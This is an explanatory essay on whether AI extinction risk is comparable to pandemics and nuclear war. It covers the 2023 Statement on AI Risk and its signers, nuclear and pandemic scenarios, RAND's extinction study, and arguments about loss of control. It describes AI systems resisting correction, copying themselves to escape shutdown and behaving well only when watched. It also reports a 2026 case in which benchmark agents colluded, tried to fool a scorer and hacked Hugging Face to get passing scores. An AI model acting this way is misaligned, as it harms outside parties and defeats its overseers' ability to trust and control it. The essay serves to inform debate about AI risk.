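# Is AI an extinction threat on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, and does saying so serve the companies that build it?

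## The 2023 statement and what it claims

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Several hundred researchers, executives and public figures signed it. Apart from a short preamble and the names, the statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

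The statement started two arguments that continue today. One is about whether AI belongs next to pandemics and nuclear weapons, which have already killed people on a large scale. The other is about the signatories, who included the heads of three leading AI companies. Critics, among them the law professor Ryan Calo in a 2023 essay for Undark, replied that the warning benefits those who build the technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised that suspicion on the first day, asking in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Both arguments depend on what the statement asserts, which is rather less than its reputation suggests.

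The worry is about as old as the field. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, warned in 1951 that people should expect "machines to take control". *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) contrasts his warning with the reluctance of many present-day researchers to discuss the subject. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid every human at such work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, traces a recurring idea in later work back to him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a general readership in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its model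 GPT-4, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed it, including Elon Musk, but O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign and rejected the pause.

Two months later some of the same leaders signed the 2023 statement, which committed them to much less. It proposes no pause or law and sets no date. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted 22 words and reported that the brevity was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted people to be able to sign even if they disagreed about the form of the danger or about the remedy, and he told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. According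 to the preamble, the statement aims to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" that many experts take the most severe risks seriously. In game theory, common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing and also knows that everyone else knows it. Hendrycks complained that AI researchers worried privately but did not know that their colleagues worried too. Because the text is so short, each signer had to fill in the missing parts alone, and they did not all do so in the same way.

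### Who signed

Roose reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release. The Center for AI Safety first showed the statement to a few well-known researchers, and it spread from them to the AI labs, where some employees signed it. Staff checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023) reported that 38 members of DeepMind signed, but that Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, who ran Google and Microsoft, did not. No leader of Meta signed, and neither did Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research.

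The academics included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google that month, saying he wanted to speak more freely. Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley also signed, as did professors at several Chinese universities and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

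Many of the other signatories belonged to neither camp. A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has a longer list that includes a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, an infectious-disease physician at Stanford, the philosophers David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, a sitting congressman, and the climate writer Bill McKibben. The nuclear and disease specialists are few but important to the comparison, because they know the dangers AI is being compared with and might have been expected to object. Their signatures show that they did not mind seeing AI listed alongside their own subjects, which is some evidence about priorities. Because their expertise is not in AI, the signatures are hardly any evidence of how likely an AI disaster is.

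The signers of the 2023 statement are hard to divide into "industry" and "independent" names. The center's page sorts them into "AI Scientists", which includes Hassabis and Amodei as well as Hinton, and "Other Notable Figures", which includes Altman and McKibben. Some signers listed both a university and a company, including Roger Grosse (University of Toronto and Anthropic) and Elad Hazan (Princeton and Google DeepMind). So it is wrong to describe the statement as a message from either the AI companies or disinterested scientists.

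### Extinction and its neighbours

Writers in this debate switch between four overlapping terms. Extinction risk is the chance that a cause kills all humans, or so many that the species does not recover. Existential risk is broader. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom applied the term to any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without ending it, and authors differ on how large the share must be. Societal-scale risk, the loosest of the four, is a risk of harm to whole societies. The 2023 statement uses this term for the class that includes AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

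One of Bostrom's examples helps distinguish extinction, existential catastrophe and societal-scale harm. He imagined a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, and he classed it as horrible but endurable because humanity could eventually recover. If such a regime ruled the entire world and could never be removed, people would go on living and having children, so humanity would not be extinct. It would still be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because the loss would be drastic and permanent. The ten-year Reich would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe, but it would clearly be societal-scale harm.

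The gap also opens in the other direction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, pointed out that humanity will die out at some time whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. An end that came as late as physics allows would be extinction without being a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions. What people fear is extinction that comes early. (Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, is herself one of the signers.)

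The US code, as published on GovInfo, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction", which excludes a permanent dictatorship. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, traces that wording to the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Legislators and philosophers can therefore mean different sets of outcomes by "existential risk".

The 2023 statement uses "extinction", the narrowest of these words, only for AI. It names pandemics and nuclear war without specifying an outcome. Covid-19, for example, killed millions but came nowhere near ending the species. A signer can consistently believe that AI might kill everyone and that no pandemic or nuclear war ever would. Much of the confusion about "on a par" arises because the statement places the worst outcome of AI alongside the full range of outcomes from pandemics and nuclear war.

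### What "alongside" can mean

The word that carries the comparison allows at least four readings:

- equal probability, so that extinction from AI is about as likely as a pandemic or a nuclear war;
- an equal number of deaths;
- an equal claim to priority, so that governments and researchers should treat the danger as seriously and work on it as hard;
- membership of one class of problem, with nothing implied about rank inside the class.

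The statement commits its signers to the claims that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and that this risk belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. It recommends mitigation but gives no probability for AI or any other risk. It also cannot mean that all three would kill equal numbers of people, because extinction would kill everyone and not every pandemic or nuclear war would.

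Two dangers can have equal priority even if their probabilities and death tolls differ greatly. In an invented example, one danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 80 million. Chance multiplied by deaths gives 8 million expected deaths for each. Someone who ranked dangers by expected deaths alone would give them the same priority, although the second is 100 times as likely and would kill one-hundredth as many people. A sensible ranking would also consider other things, such as how much good an extra dollar does and how much one values future generations, so priority depends even less on probability alone.

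The sentence still implies that the chance of extinction from AI is too large to ignore, since someone who put it at one in a trillion could hardly sign in good faith. It also implies that people can reduce that chance. But "equal" may be slightly too strong even for priority. Strictly, "alongside" means only that AI belongs on the list of global priorities, whatever its rank. Equal priority is the natural inference, though, and Hendrycks drew it himself in the press release, where he called for "the same level of effort" that countries had put into reducing nuclear risk.

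Grouping such threats in a single class was not new in 2023, and it had never implied that they were equally likely. A 2022 Senate bill, available on GovInfo, grouped severe pandemics and nuclear war with asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and threats from emerging technologies. The bill's definition covers threats that could do catastrophic damage "with varying likelihood", so the list does not imply that an asteroid strike is as probable as a pandemic.

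The publicity went further than the sentence, and it would be unfair to blame journalists alone, because the exaggeration began with the center. Its press release ran under a headline that placed the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and most people will take "scale" to mean a danger's size or likelihood before they think of its place in a budget. Newspapers and websites followed. Roose wrote of a societal risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars, The Spokesman-Review had "on par with nukes", and Engadget used a similar phrase in its headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement* said that the signers "bluntly" equated the dangers. The closest paraphrase was in The Decoder's *Existential risk*, which described a call for extreme AI risks "to be taken as seriously as nuclear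 war", the claim about priority that the signers had endorsed.

### How signers and doubters read it

Two days after the statement was published, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security who had signed it, took much of it back. He had read it mainly as a claim about what kind of risk AI is and how much priority it deserves. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he recalled thinking that he would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". But he did not believe that AI could drive humanity extinct, and when he saw the headlines he realised that he appeared to have said so. He wrote that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

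On reflection, Schneier accepted the comparison with nuclear war but thought the word "extinction" was a mistake. His case doesn't show how many other signers overlooked that word, but it does mean the list can't be read as a count of people who expect AI to kill everyone, or who even think it possible.

Other signatories emphasized different parts of the statement. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told TechTarget that she saw it as a precaution against unlikely but extreme outcomes and a call to map them. She thought this mapping would make it clearer whether the danger equals that of nuclear war or a pandemic, so she signed without holding that it does. David Krueger, the Cambridge computer scientist who had helped to push for the statement, told O'Brien that he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk" and saw many ways for things to go badly, of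 which extinction caused by AI systems out of human control was historically the most disputed. McKibben argued that the world had ignored early warnings about the climate and that it would be smart to think through the risks of AI in time. Bengio seems to have been more directly afraid. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he wrote to test his own reasoning, he said that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

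The most careful early objection was to the claim about priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. In their view, if the signers believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand control to governments. But if the signers believed, as the three suspected most did, that such a system was some way off and needed a scientific advance nobody could foresee, then the risk was not urgent, and harms already under way should come first.

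Hendrycks told O'Brien that nobody was saying GPT-4 or ChatGPT posed a risk of extinction, and he compared the signers to nuclear scientists in the 1930s who urged care before anyone had a bomb. That answers part of the objection, because a distant danger can still require work now. Countries prepare for pandemics in years without one because vaccines and surveillance networks take longer to build than an outbreak takes to spread. The rest of the objection stands, because preparation competes with other uses of the same attention, and the statement gives no reason to rank extinction above nearer harms from AI, or even level with them. Schneier, a signer, quoted this part of the argument and agreed with it.

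Others doubted that the evidence supported the comparison. Tim Wu, a former technology adviser at the White House, had said in an interview the week before publication that AI was already doing clear harm but that nobody had yet shown it to be like nuclear technology. Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works, argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* against the focus on a rogue superintelligence. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said much the same in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers in which he said he respected some of the signers but admitted that he did not see what they saw.

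A simpler complaint is that the 2023 statement doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* made the same criticism of the March letter, whose rhetorical questions left readers with "a generic sense of alarm" and no specific route to human extinction. Hendrycks more or less said that the 2023 statement had to omit this explanation to bring its signatories together. Readers can draw on history to work out how nuclear war or a pandemic could cause extinction, but in May 2023 most could not do the same for AI.

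The dispute flared up again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the warning's views at more than 110 million. Some onlookers took a senior colleague's support for him as "fear marketing" ahead of the company's stock-market listing. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) called the constant talk of the end of the world absurd and harmful. A security researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) said that such scenarios help the labs to recruit. On 9 October, Serazio (2026) repeated the charge from 2023 in the headline *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

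## How nuclear war, pandemics and AI could each kill on a global scale

In the familiar scenarios for nuclear war and pandemics, a great many people die but humanity survives. The AI scenarios end in extinction, but nothing in history resembles them, so readers have to judge each one by its assumptions.

### Nuclear war

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, according to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Russia and the United States own almost nine-tenths of them. The world total has fallen from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s, but *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what could end humanity, notes that tensions between the nuclear powers have grown and that governments have not renewed important arms treaties.

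A nuclear war could start with a planned attack, a false alarm or a conventional war that one side was losing. It might stay small, but both sides would have reasons to escalate. Commanders who expect an attack on their missiles may prefer to fire them first, and wrecked communications would make it hard to agree on a ceasefire.

In a nuclear war, hunger would probably kill more people than the bombs. Bombs on cities start firestorms, which carry soot into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight warms the soot and lifts it higher, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and winds spread it around the world. The soot blocks sunlight for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose in the same way and lasted for months, which is some evidence for the mechanism, though the quantities were tiny by comparison.

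The estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites for the resulting famine comes from Xia and colleagues, who in 2022 fed the output of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries. Three of their six scenarios show the range:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (India and Pakistan) | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
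| 47 (India and Pakistan, larger arsenals) | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 (Russia, the United States and allies) | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The calories from major crops fall by about 7 percent worldwide in the smallest war, and by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years after the largest. The number of famine deaths depends on how people respond as well as on the amount of soot. The famine figures are for a world in which countries stop exporting food and people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. If the survivors instead ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even in the 47-million-tonne scenario, though such sharing is unlikely after a nuclear war.

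The physics is also disputed. Reisner and colleagues predicted in 2019 that less soot would form and that it would spread less widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts their work with the famine estimate. If they are right, far fewer people would starve.

The case that nuclear war would cause human extinction is weak. Even the worst scenario in the table leaves around a billion people with food, out of a population of 6.7 billion (the figure for 2010). Australia does comparatively well because its wheat crop in the model shrinks little or even increases. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though he expects it would badly weaken humanity's ability to survive whatever came next.

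### Pandemics

Pandemics have the longest record of the three. Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from 17.4 million to 100 million, or between 1 and 5 percent of everyone then alive. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by official counts and perhaps two or three times as many by estimates of excess deaths, which is still well under half a percent of the world's population. The worst case on record was regional, in the Americas, where ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 percent of the indigenous population after European colonists brought new diseases. Indigenous peoples survived even there, though they had no immunity to the diseases and were also being conquered.

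He knows of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic could plausibly cause extinction. The disease would have to reach almost every human group and kill or sterilise almost everyone it reached. Victims of a disease that kills quickly have little time to pass it on, people avoid others once they notice an outbreak, and some people are usually resistant.

Killing everybody would also be hard, because even a tiny fraction of humanity is a lot of people. A pathogen that infected all 8 billion people and killed 99.99 percent of them would leave 800,000 alive. A few thousand people could eventually revive the species, according to an article in Scientific American. To leave only 4,000, the pathogen would have to spare no more than one person in two million. These figures are a bit too optimistic, though, because they ignore conditions after the plague. If 99.99 percent of people died, a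 city of a million would have 100 survivors and no working water supply, and many of them might die before they found each other.

An engineered pathogen could escape some of these limits. Its designer could try to combine a long period without symptoms with a high death rate, or release several agents in many cities at once. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from Gopal and colleagues. In the first, a "wildfire" pandemic spreads so fast that food, water, power and policing break down. In the second, a "stealth" agent infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill. Both end in the collapse of civilisation, which may or may not lead to extinction.

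A stranger possibility is mirror bacteria. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a synthetic bacterium made from the mirror-image versions might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards creating one.

People who want this kind of outcome are rare, but they have existed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to wipe out everyone except its own few thousand members. It tried and failed to turn anthrax into a weapon, then killed people on a local scale with nerve agent. Much of the concern about AI and biology is that AI could give such a group the skill that Aum's members lacked.

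### Three routes from AI to mass death

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates extinction scenarios involving accidents and misuse from those involving AI systems with goals of their own. Other writers add scenarios in which humans slowly lose power.

Someone who wants to kill on a vast scale could **misuse** an AI system to get the expertise they lack. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment as an early sign of this danger. Urbina and colleagues took an AI system built to find medicines and used it to design toxic chemicals instead. It proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known agent. These were only computer designs, and nobody made the chemicals.

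The misuse route assumes that attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge. If they mainly lack laboratory skill, equipment or a way to spread the agent, good advice helps them less. It also assumes that they get past the AI system's safeguards and the checks at companies that make DNA to order. Even if they manage all this, the pathogen would still have to reach the islanders and the one person in two million to kill everyone.

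**Loss of control.** This is the route that most of the literature has in mind when it speaks of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as a chain of five steps, and each rests on an assumption that a critic can attack:

1. People build a system whose goals differ from what they meant. King Midas had the same trouble when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then tried to eat. The assumption is that nobody finds a dependable way to give machines the intended goals in time.
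2. The system seeks things that help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its goals unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It assumes a system that pursues its goals doggedly over long periods, which a tool that finishes a task and stops would not do.
3. The system becomes far more capable than people, perhaps through the intelligence explosion that Good described. This assumes that better AI researchers, if they are machines, keep finding large improvements and that shortages of chips and electricity do not slow them much.
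4. People notice the problem and try to correct it, and the system resists. This assumes that they notice late, after the system has acquired some means of resisting.
5. The system prevails and people die. This assumes that superior planning and persuasion translate into power over the physical world, and that nothing in the system's goals leads it to spare us.

The last step does not require malice. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a system that reshapes the Earth's environment for its own purposes and is as indifferent to human survival as a builder is to the ants on a site. The third step may be less necessary than it looks, because millions of copies of a system no smarter than a capable person might be hard enough to control. The fifth step is the weakest because it is the least specific about what physically happens.

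**Gradual loss of power.** AI could also displace people without a fight. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects that humanity could lose all power and die out, either quickly in a "rogue AI" event or gradually. In the gradual case, companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI because those that refuse fall behind. Governments come to depend on machines for their income and their armies, so they have less reason to look after citizens who neither pay taxes nor serve as soldiers. Vredenburgh discusses a related distinction by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh between decisive risks, such as nuclear war, which strike abruptly, and accumulative risks, which build up through smaller harms.

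The slow route assumes that machines become cheaper than people at nearly all work, including physical work, and that voters and governments fail to reverse the trend while they still can. For this to end in extinction, the machines would also have to take away the land, energy or food that people live on. Otherwise, people without power might live on as dependants for a very long time. That could well be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but it would not be extinction, which is the risk named in the 2023 statement.

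### RAND's search for a scenario

In 2025, RAND, an American research institute known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, studied how AI could physically cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted a scenario only if it killed every human, and they considered whether an AI could do this, leaving aside whether it would want to.

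The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Nuclear weapons did not meet the team's test for an extinction threat. Even if an AI fired every warhead at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the world has too few warheads to irradiate all its farmland. Ordinary global warming did not meet the test either, because people could move towards the poles.

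Pathogens came closer to causing extinction. Vermeer's team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality and that an AI could spread it fast and far. But some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they heard the news, and the AI would have to hunt them down after the power grid and data centres it ran on had collapsed. The team could not say whether extinction by this route was likely, but wrote, in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

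The strongest challenge to the hypothesis was a scenario involving gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute to it. The team also considered combinations of threats. A plague would not need to be as lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors had gathered.

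In all these scenarios, the RAND team concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it are dead.

The attempt fails if any one of them is missing. Vermeer nevertheless thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The study is therefore only modestly reassuring. The team began as sceptics trying to show that no extinction scenario existed, but found one they could not rule out and another that would physically work if anyone managed to carry it out.

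The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argued in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team had used the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. Once an AI was in control, the group argued, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The group also saw no reason for a very capable system to limit itself to three methods that human analysts had thought of.

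The Dutch example only partly supports the group's argument, because the German army was already in the country and had been fighting for days. The bombs alone did not win the surrender, and an AI would need some equivalent of that army. But the group's underlying point is sound. RAND lists the intent to exterminate as a requirement, and much of its list concerns hiding the work from people who could stop it. A system that had already taken control would not need to hide, and it might end human life as a side effect of some other project. The RAND study is good evidence that a direct attack on the whole species is very hard, but it has little bearing on what happens after people have lost control by other means.

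### The three dangers compared

| | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical record | Two cities bombed in 1945; no war with nuclear weapons on both sides | Many, with up to 5 percent of humanity dead in 1918 | No comparable disaster |
| Physical mechanism | Blast well understood; famine modelled, with the amount of soot in dispute | Infection well understood; near-total lethality never observed | Borrowed from existing weapons in cases of misuse; largely open after loss of control |
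| Deterrence | Strong between states, useless against a false alarm | Weak against secret release or attackers ready to die | May restrain states and companies; doubtful against a system already out of control |
| Safeguards | Treaties, inspections, rules for launch | Vaccines, disease surveillance, a ban on biological weapons | Company rules, new laws, safety research |
| Benefits lost through restraint | Mainly the security that states think the weapons give them | Some medical and biological research | Potentially very large, across medicine, science and the economy |

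Judged by the historical record of mass death, AI plainly does not belong with pandemics and nuclear war. But none of the three has ever caused human extinction, and nobody would be left to record it if one had, so past deaths are a poor guide to the 2023 statement's claim about AI.

A more telling difference is how well deterrence works against each threat. A small number of people can order a nuclear attack, and each knows that the other side would answer. This arrangement is frightening, but diplomats can negotiate over it, and warheads are large enough for inspectors to count. A pathogen can come from an unknown laboratory, and a cult that welcomes the end of the world has little to fear from retaliation. AI models are software that people can copy, and the threat of retaliation deters only an agent that has something to lose and believes the threat.

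The older dangers are not well guarded, however. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons worldwide, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, take the comparison from the philosopher Toby Ord. A danger can therefore be listed as a global priority, as pandemics are, without having a large budget.

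AI differs most from nuclear weapons and pandemics in its benefits. A government can dismantle its warheads without losing any medicines, and few people outside it would miss the weapons, but if it stops AI development it gives up whatever good the technology would have done. Vermeer uses this to argue against a shutdown in Scientific American, saying that people care a great deal about the benefits and should not forgo them to avoid a catastrophe that is possible but highly uncertain. That is a fair point about what the most drastic remedy would sacrifice, but it does not make the danger any smaller, and narrower measures, such as keeping AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, would sacrifice less.

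### Whether AI is only a multiplier

If AI would kill people with nuclear weapons and pathogens, perhaps it should not be listed as a separate threat. On this view, AI makes nuclear war and pandemics more likely or more deadly, so listing all three counts some deaths twice.

A year before the 2023 statement, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had worked out much of the case that AI multiplies other risks. They borrowed Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely or leaves humanity less able to respond to it. War between great powers is the usual example. A race for better AI between two nuclear states could raise tension until one of them strikes first. AI could also upset the balance between them by helping one gain access to the other's secrets. In a pandemic, the systems that choose what people see on social media could spread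 false claims about vaccines and erode the trust that quarantines depend on. AI tools for biology might also help someone design the pathogen.

None of these paths requires a machine smarter than people, and a flawed machine may be more dangerous. Lajoie and Sridhar argued that an AI in charge of a nuclear strike system is more likely to cause disaster because it is flawed than because it is superintelligent. The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* needed only a tape listing the conditions for setting off the bombs.

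In a world that had scrapped its nuclear weapons and could stop any outbreak within days, misuse of AI would lose most of its power to kill on a global scale, so the objection is largely right about misuse. Loss of control would be less dangerous but would remain a threat, because the warming gases RAND describes require neither warheads nor germs, and an AI system in control could find other means. The danger from a slow loss of human power would hardly change.

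On the figures above, a large nuclear war would kill over ten times as many people by famine as by blast, but the war is still considered the cause, because preventing those deaths means stopping the missiles from being launched. By the same reasoning, loss of control of AI deserves its own entry. Fewer warheads and better pandemic surveillance, both of which Vermeer recommends, would limit the damage but would not show whether an AI system has the goals its makers intended. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen seem to agree, since they kept AI with human-level general abilities and the wrong goals as a separate source of risk.

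AI should be listed separately from nuclear war and pandemics only if there is a serious possibility that humans will lose control of it or gradually lose power to it. Someone who thinks misuse is the only serious risk from AI could count it under pandemics, and that would leave out little.

### Chances to stop a dangerous system

Even someone who accepts the chain of steps towards loss of control may doubt that people would do nothing to stop it. Lajoie and Sridhar made the fullest case for this doubt in a 2023 essay for Noema magazine, written with Blake Richards of McGill University and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They granted for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, then asked how one species has ever wiped out another. They found three ways, none of which depends mainly on superior intelligence: competing for the same resources, hunting or consuming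 the other species, and changing its environment. In the Late Devonian, plants probably changed the atmosphere so much that three-quarters of all species died, though many of those species were presumably more intelligent than plants.

They argued that AI was not in a position to do any of the three. It does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligence would recognise this and keep humanity alive, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories to do without people, who could reconsider at each large step towards such an economy. It cannot hunt people unless governments give it weapons of mass destruction, and they could reconsider before doing so. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people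 choose to build. They did not call extinction impossible, but they thought the warning signs would come early enough for the world to wait for them before making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 letter, restated the argument formally. It holds that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, and that people can prevent the catastrophe because they can intervene at any of them. Swoboda and colleagues replied by separating the checkpoints that come before a superintelligence exists from those that come after.

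They thought the later ones were nearly worthless. A system that outdid people in virtually every field would also outdo them at persuasion, finance and hacking. It could make money on the markets, pay or deceive people into helping it, and break into weapons systems it had not been given control of. Switching it off might fail because it had copied itself elsewhere, or might be ruinous because power grids and banks had come to depend on it. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk himself, though he meant misuse.

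Swoboda and colleagues found the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build the system at all, more promising, but it works only if developers recognise that they are about to create something dangerous and everyone able to build it agrees to hold back. New abilities have surprised developers before, and tools for looking inside a model can give plausible but wrong explanations. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 letter. If companies would not stop when profits were still small, Swoboda and colleagues doubted that they would stop when much more was at stake.

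The reply is strongest on cooperation, where it has a real example. Its argument about the later checkpoints is partly true by definition, because a machine that is better than people at everything will also be better at escaping. Hacking a bank would not give an AI a chip factory, and the Noema article is right that an AI without one would still need people. But it could need people and still rule them. If it depended on human engineers, it would have a reason to keep them alive, but no obvious reason to obey them or to preserve everybody else.

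Both sides say little about the period when AI systems might be able to do serious damage but could still be caught and shut down. If that period is long and its failures are visible and survivable, the checkpoints exist and people may learn to use them. The argument from checkpoints is much weaker if the period is short, or if the systems learn to behave well whenever someone is watching.

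## What tests and incidents show about AI's dangers

In his 2023 essay for Undark, Ryan Calo gave a technical reason for thinking extinction from AI unlikely. He saw "no obvious path" from the models of the time, which predicted the next word, sound or pixel, to an AI that could form a hostile intent or "circumvent our every effort to contain it". His discussion of the signers' motives, which takes up much of the essay, relies on this premise, because a loud warning about a real danger needs much less explaining than one about a remote danger.

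In 2023 both sides had to argue mostly from theory, because chatbots at the time answered a question and then stopped. By 2026 the leading companies were running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Some of these agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark had broken in. ExploitGym measures how well AI systems can find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

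*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days and gave them free use of its models, but did not pay them.

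On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym's developers had accidentally included weaknesses that nobody could exploit. Once the agents had found each other, they divided the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group.

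Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of making contact, the agents had already worked out how to produce a correct answer for any of their tasks. But they had inferred from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would check how each agent had reached its answer and disqualify any that cheated. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check, and the attack grew out of that effort. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check into the test, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed.

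Hugging Face's own investigators interpreted the motive differently. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, they believed the intruding agent guessed that the site might hold the benchmark's solutions and went looking for them. The difference is fairly minor, because on both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score.

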